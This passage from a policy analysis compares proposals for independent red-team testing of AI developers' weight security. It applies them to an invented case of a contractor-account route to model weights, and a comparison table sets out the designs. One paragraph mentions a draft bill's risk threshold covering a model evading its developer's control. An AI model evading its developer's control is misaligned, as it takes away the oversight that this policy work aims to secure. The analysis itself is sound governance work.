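The inside evaluators could also help with company security, even though Amodei's principles focus on models. They would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls. In the invented case, such an evaluator might have noticed that managers had postponed the engineers' request for tighter limits on contractors. But an evaluator's account would give intruders another login to steal, so the evaluator should be able to inspect who can reach the weights without being able to reach them.

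Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on developers to secure their whole development environment against outside and inside threats, including well-resourced state attackers. Under its framework, independent evaluators would review developers' risk reports. A law based on the framework would still need a separate requirement to test developers' defences with a live attack.

Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. Stanton reports that no incident prompted the decision. The delay was about as long as the eight-week repair in the invented case, and it is evidence that developers do not always put their schedules first. However, Anthropic chose to delay at a time that suited it and could have ended the delay at any moment. A developer facing an unexpected finding just before a training run might decide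 differently.

A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier pitched to Congress would give the government narrower powers than those in the November essay. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

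Federal legislation is uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation. California may therefore act first, although it has no foreign intelligence service to help choose realistic test scenarios.

### Separate money for separate jobs

In the Council on Foreign Relations plan, Nguyen and colleagues would separate setting the standards that define a safe model, building shared tools for testing it and carrying out the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the standards. Developers would fund the tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, and institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, for example, pairing RAND, for its experience with secret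 research, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, for its knowledge of civil rights.

The plan is for models but could be adapted to company tests. A neutral body would write the handbook and decide what counts as reaching the weights. Developers could pay for a practice network, a realistic copy of a training cluster with no real model on it, where red teams could train between tests. This arrangement would use the industry's knowledge of its own systems without giving a developer control over a report. It would also make it easier for experienced hackers from other fields to qualify.

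Nguyen and colleagues also propose that a small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence community, use threat intelligence to help make the tests more realistic, without writing the tests itself. They want agreements lasting several years that tie developers' funding to access, so that a company unhappy with a result could not quietly withdraw either. But they do not give anyone the power to order a repair, so a developer could keep its funding and access promises and still ignore what the evaluators found.

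Britain's AI Security Institute takes the least coercive approach. It tests models under voluntary agreements and publishes methods that others can use, including guidance on testing safeguards against misuse. Developers cooperate partly because the institute can combine its own research with information from Britain's security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's public-facing arm, advises companies on building and running AI systems securely. The two could jointly offer a threat-led test, but neither can currently make a frontier developer accept one or act on the results.

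The table sets out who would do the organiser's five jobs under each design.

| Design | Participation | Threat intelligence | Testers | Results | Repairs | Company security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Multiyear agreements with developers | Small cleared government group | Public-interest institutions | Three levels of secrecy | Nobody assigned | Not covered |
| Ball | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Nobody assigned | Licensed private bodies | Private bodies, with government audits | Private body can end the protection | Covered in general terms |
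| ARI | Federal law | No dedicated channel | Government, later with accredited firms | Government | Federal penalties and orders | Not among the five risks |
| Amodei | Federal law | Nobody assigned | Agencies or licensed organisations, plus inside evaluators | Evaluators, regulators or both | Government could block training or release | Mostly models |
| UK institute | Voluntary agreements | Help from British security agencies | Institute's own staff | Shared with the developer, some published | Developer decides | Mostly models |
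| California | State law | Nobody assigned | Independent organisations | State receives incident reports | State standards and emergency shutdown | Disclosure, but no live test |

Most of the designs don't make anyone responsible for threat intelligence, probably because they were written with model tests in mind. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone make a weapon even if they don't know which state wants one, but a red team needs that kind of intelligence to choose its scenarios.

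### Stopping the training run in the invented case

Suppose the developer in the invented case trains in its own data centre and its managers refuse even the three-week repair. Some of the six designs would change the managers' decision, but only if lawmakers extended those designs to cover company security.

Under the Council on Foreign Relations plan, the cleared group could have restored the scenario involving the cooling firm. That would have improved the test, but the managers could still have refused the repair. The British institute would likewise have good advice to give but no means of enforcing it.

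Ball's scheme could give the developer a financial reason to make the repair. On the earlier figures, the three-week repair costs the developer $50 million more than it saves. If refusing the repair were certain to end the developer's legal protection, making it would be worthwhile if that protection were worth more than $50 million, and a company with many millions of users might easily value it that highly. For the original eight-week repair, the protection would have to be worth more than $300 million. The private body would also have to be willing to lose the developer as a client, since the developer might look for a more lenient body.

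California's emergency power would be poorly suited to this case. Shutting a model down stops customers from using it but leaves its weights in the same storage, behind the same permissions. An effective order would have to restrict access to the weights, for example by requiring the company to disconnect every contractor's account from the scheduling tool.

The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would give the managers a good legal argument. A theft could cause far more than $1 billion in damage, but nobody has found an intruder, so the government would struggle to show that the danger was imminent. The broader power in Amodei's essay, to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, would be easier to use, but officials would still have to accept that a weakness in the company's network made the training itself too risky.

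ARI's blueprint has the most useful rule, though it would apply here only if the regulator added weight security to its list of risks. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development would stop until they settled the dispute. The managers could no longer gain time by arguing that the contractor's account was an unfair advantage, because the training run would be paused while they argued.

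The blueprint's emergency power would be harder to use. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The court might refuse, since there is no sign of an intruder. But even a short order could close the route the red team used while the longer repair began, because the borrowed engineer has already found that the company can cut contractors off from the scheduling tool within days.
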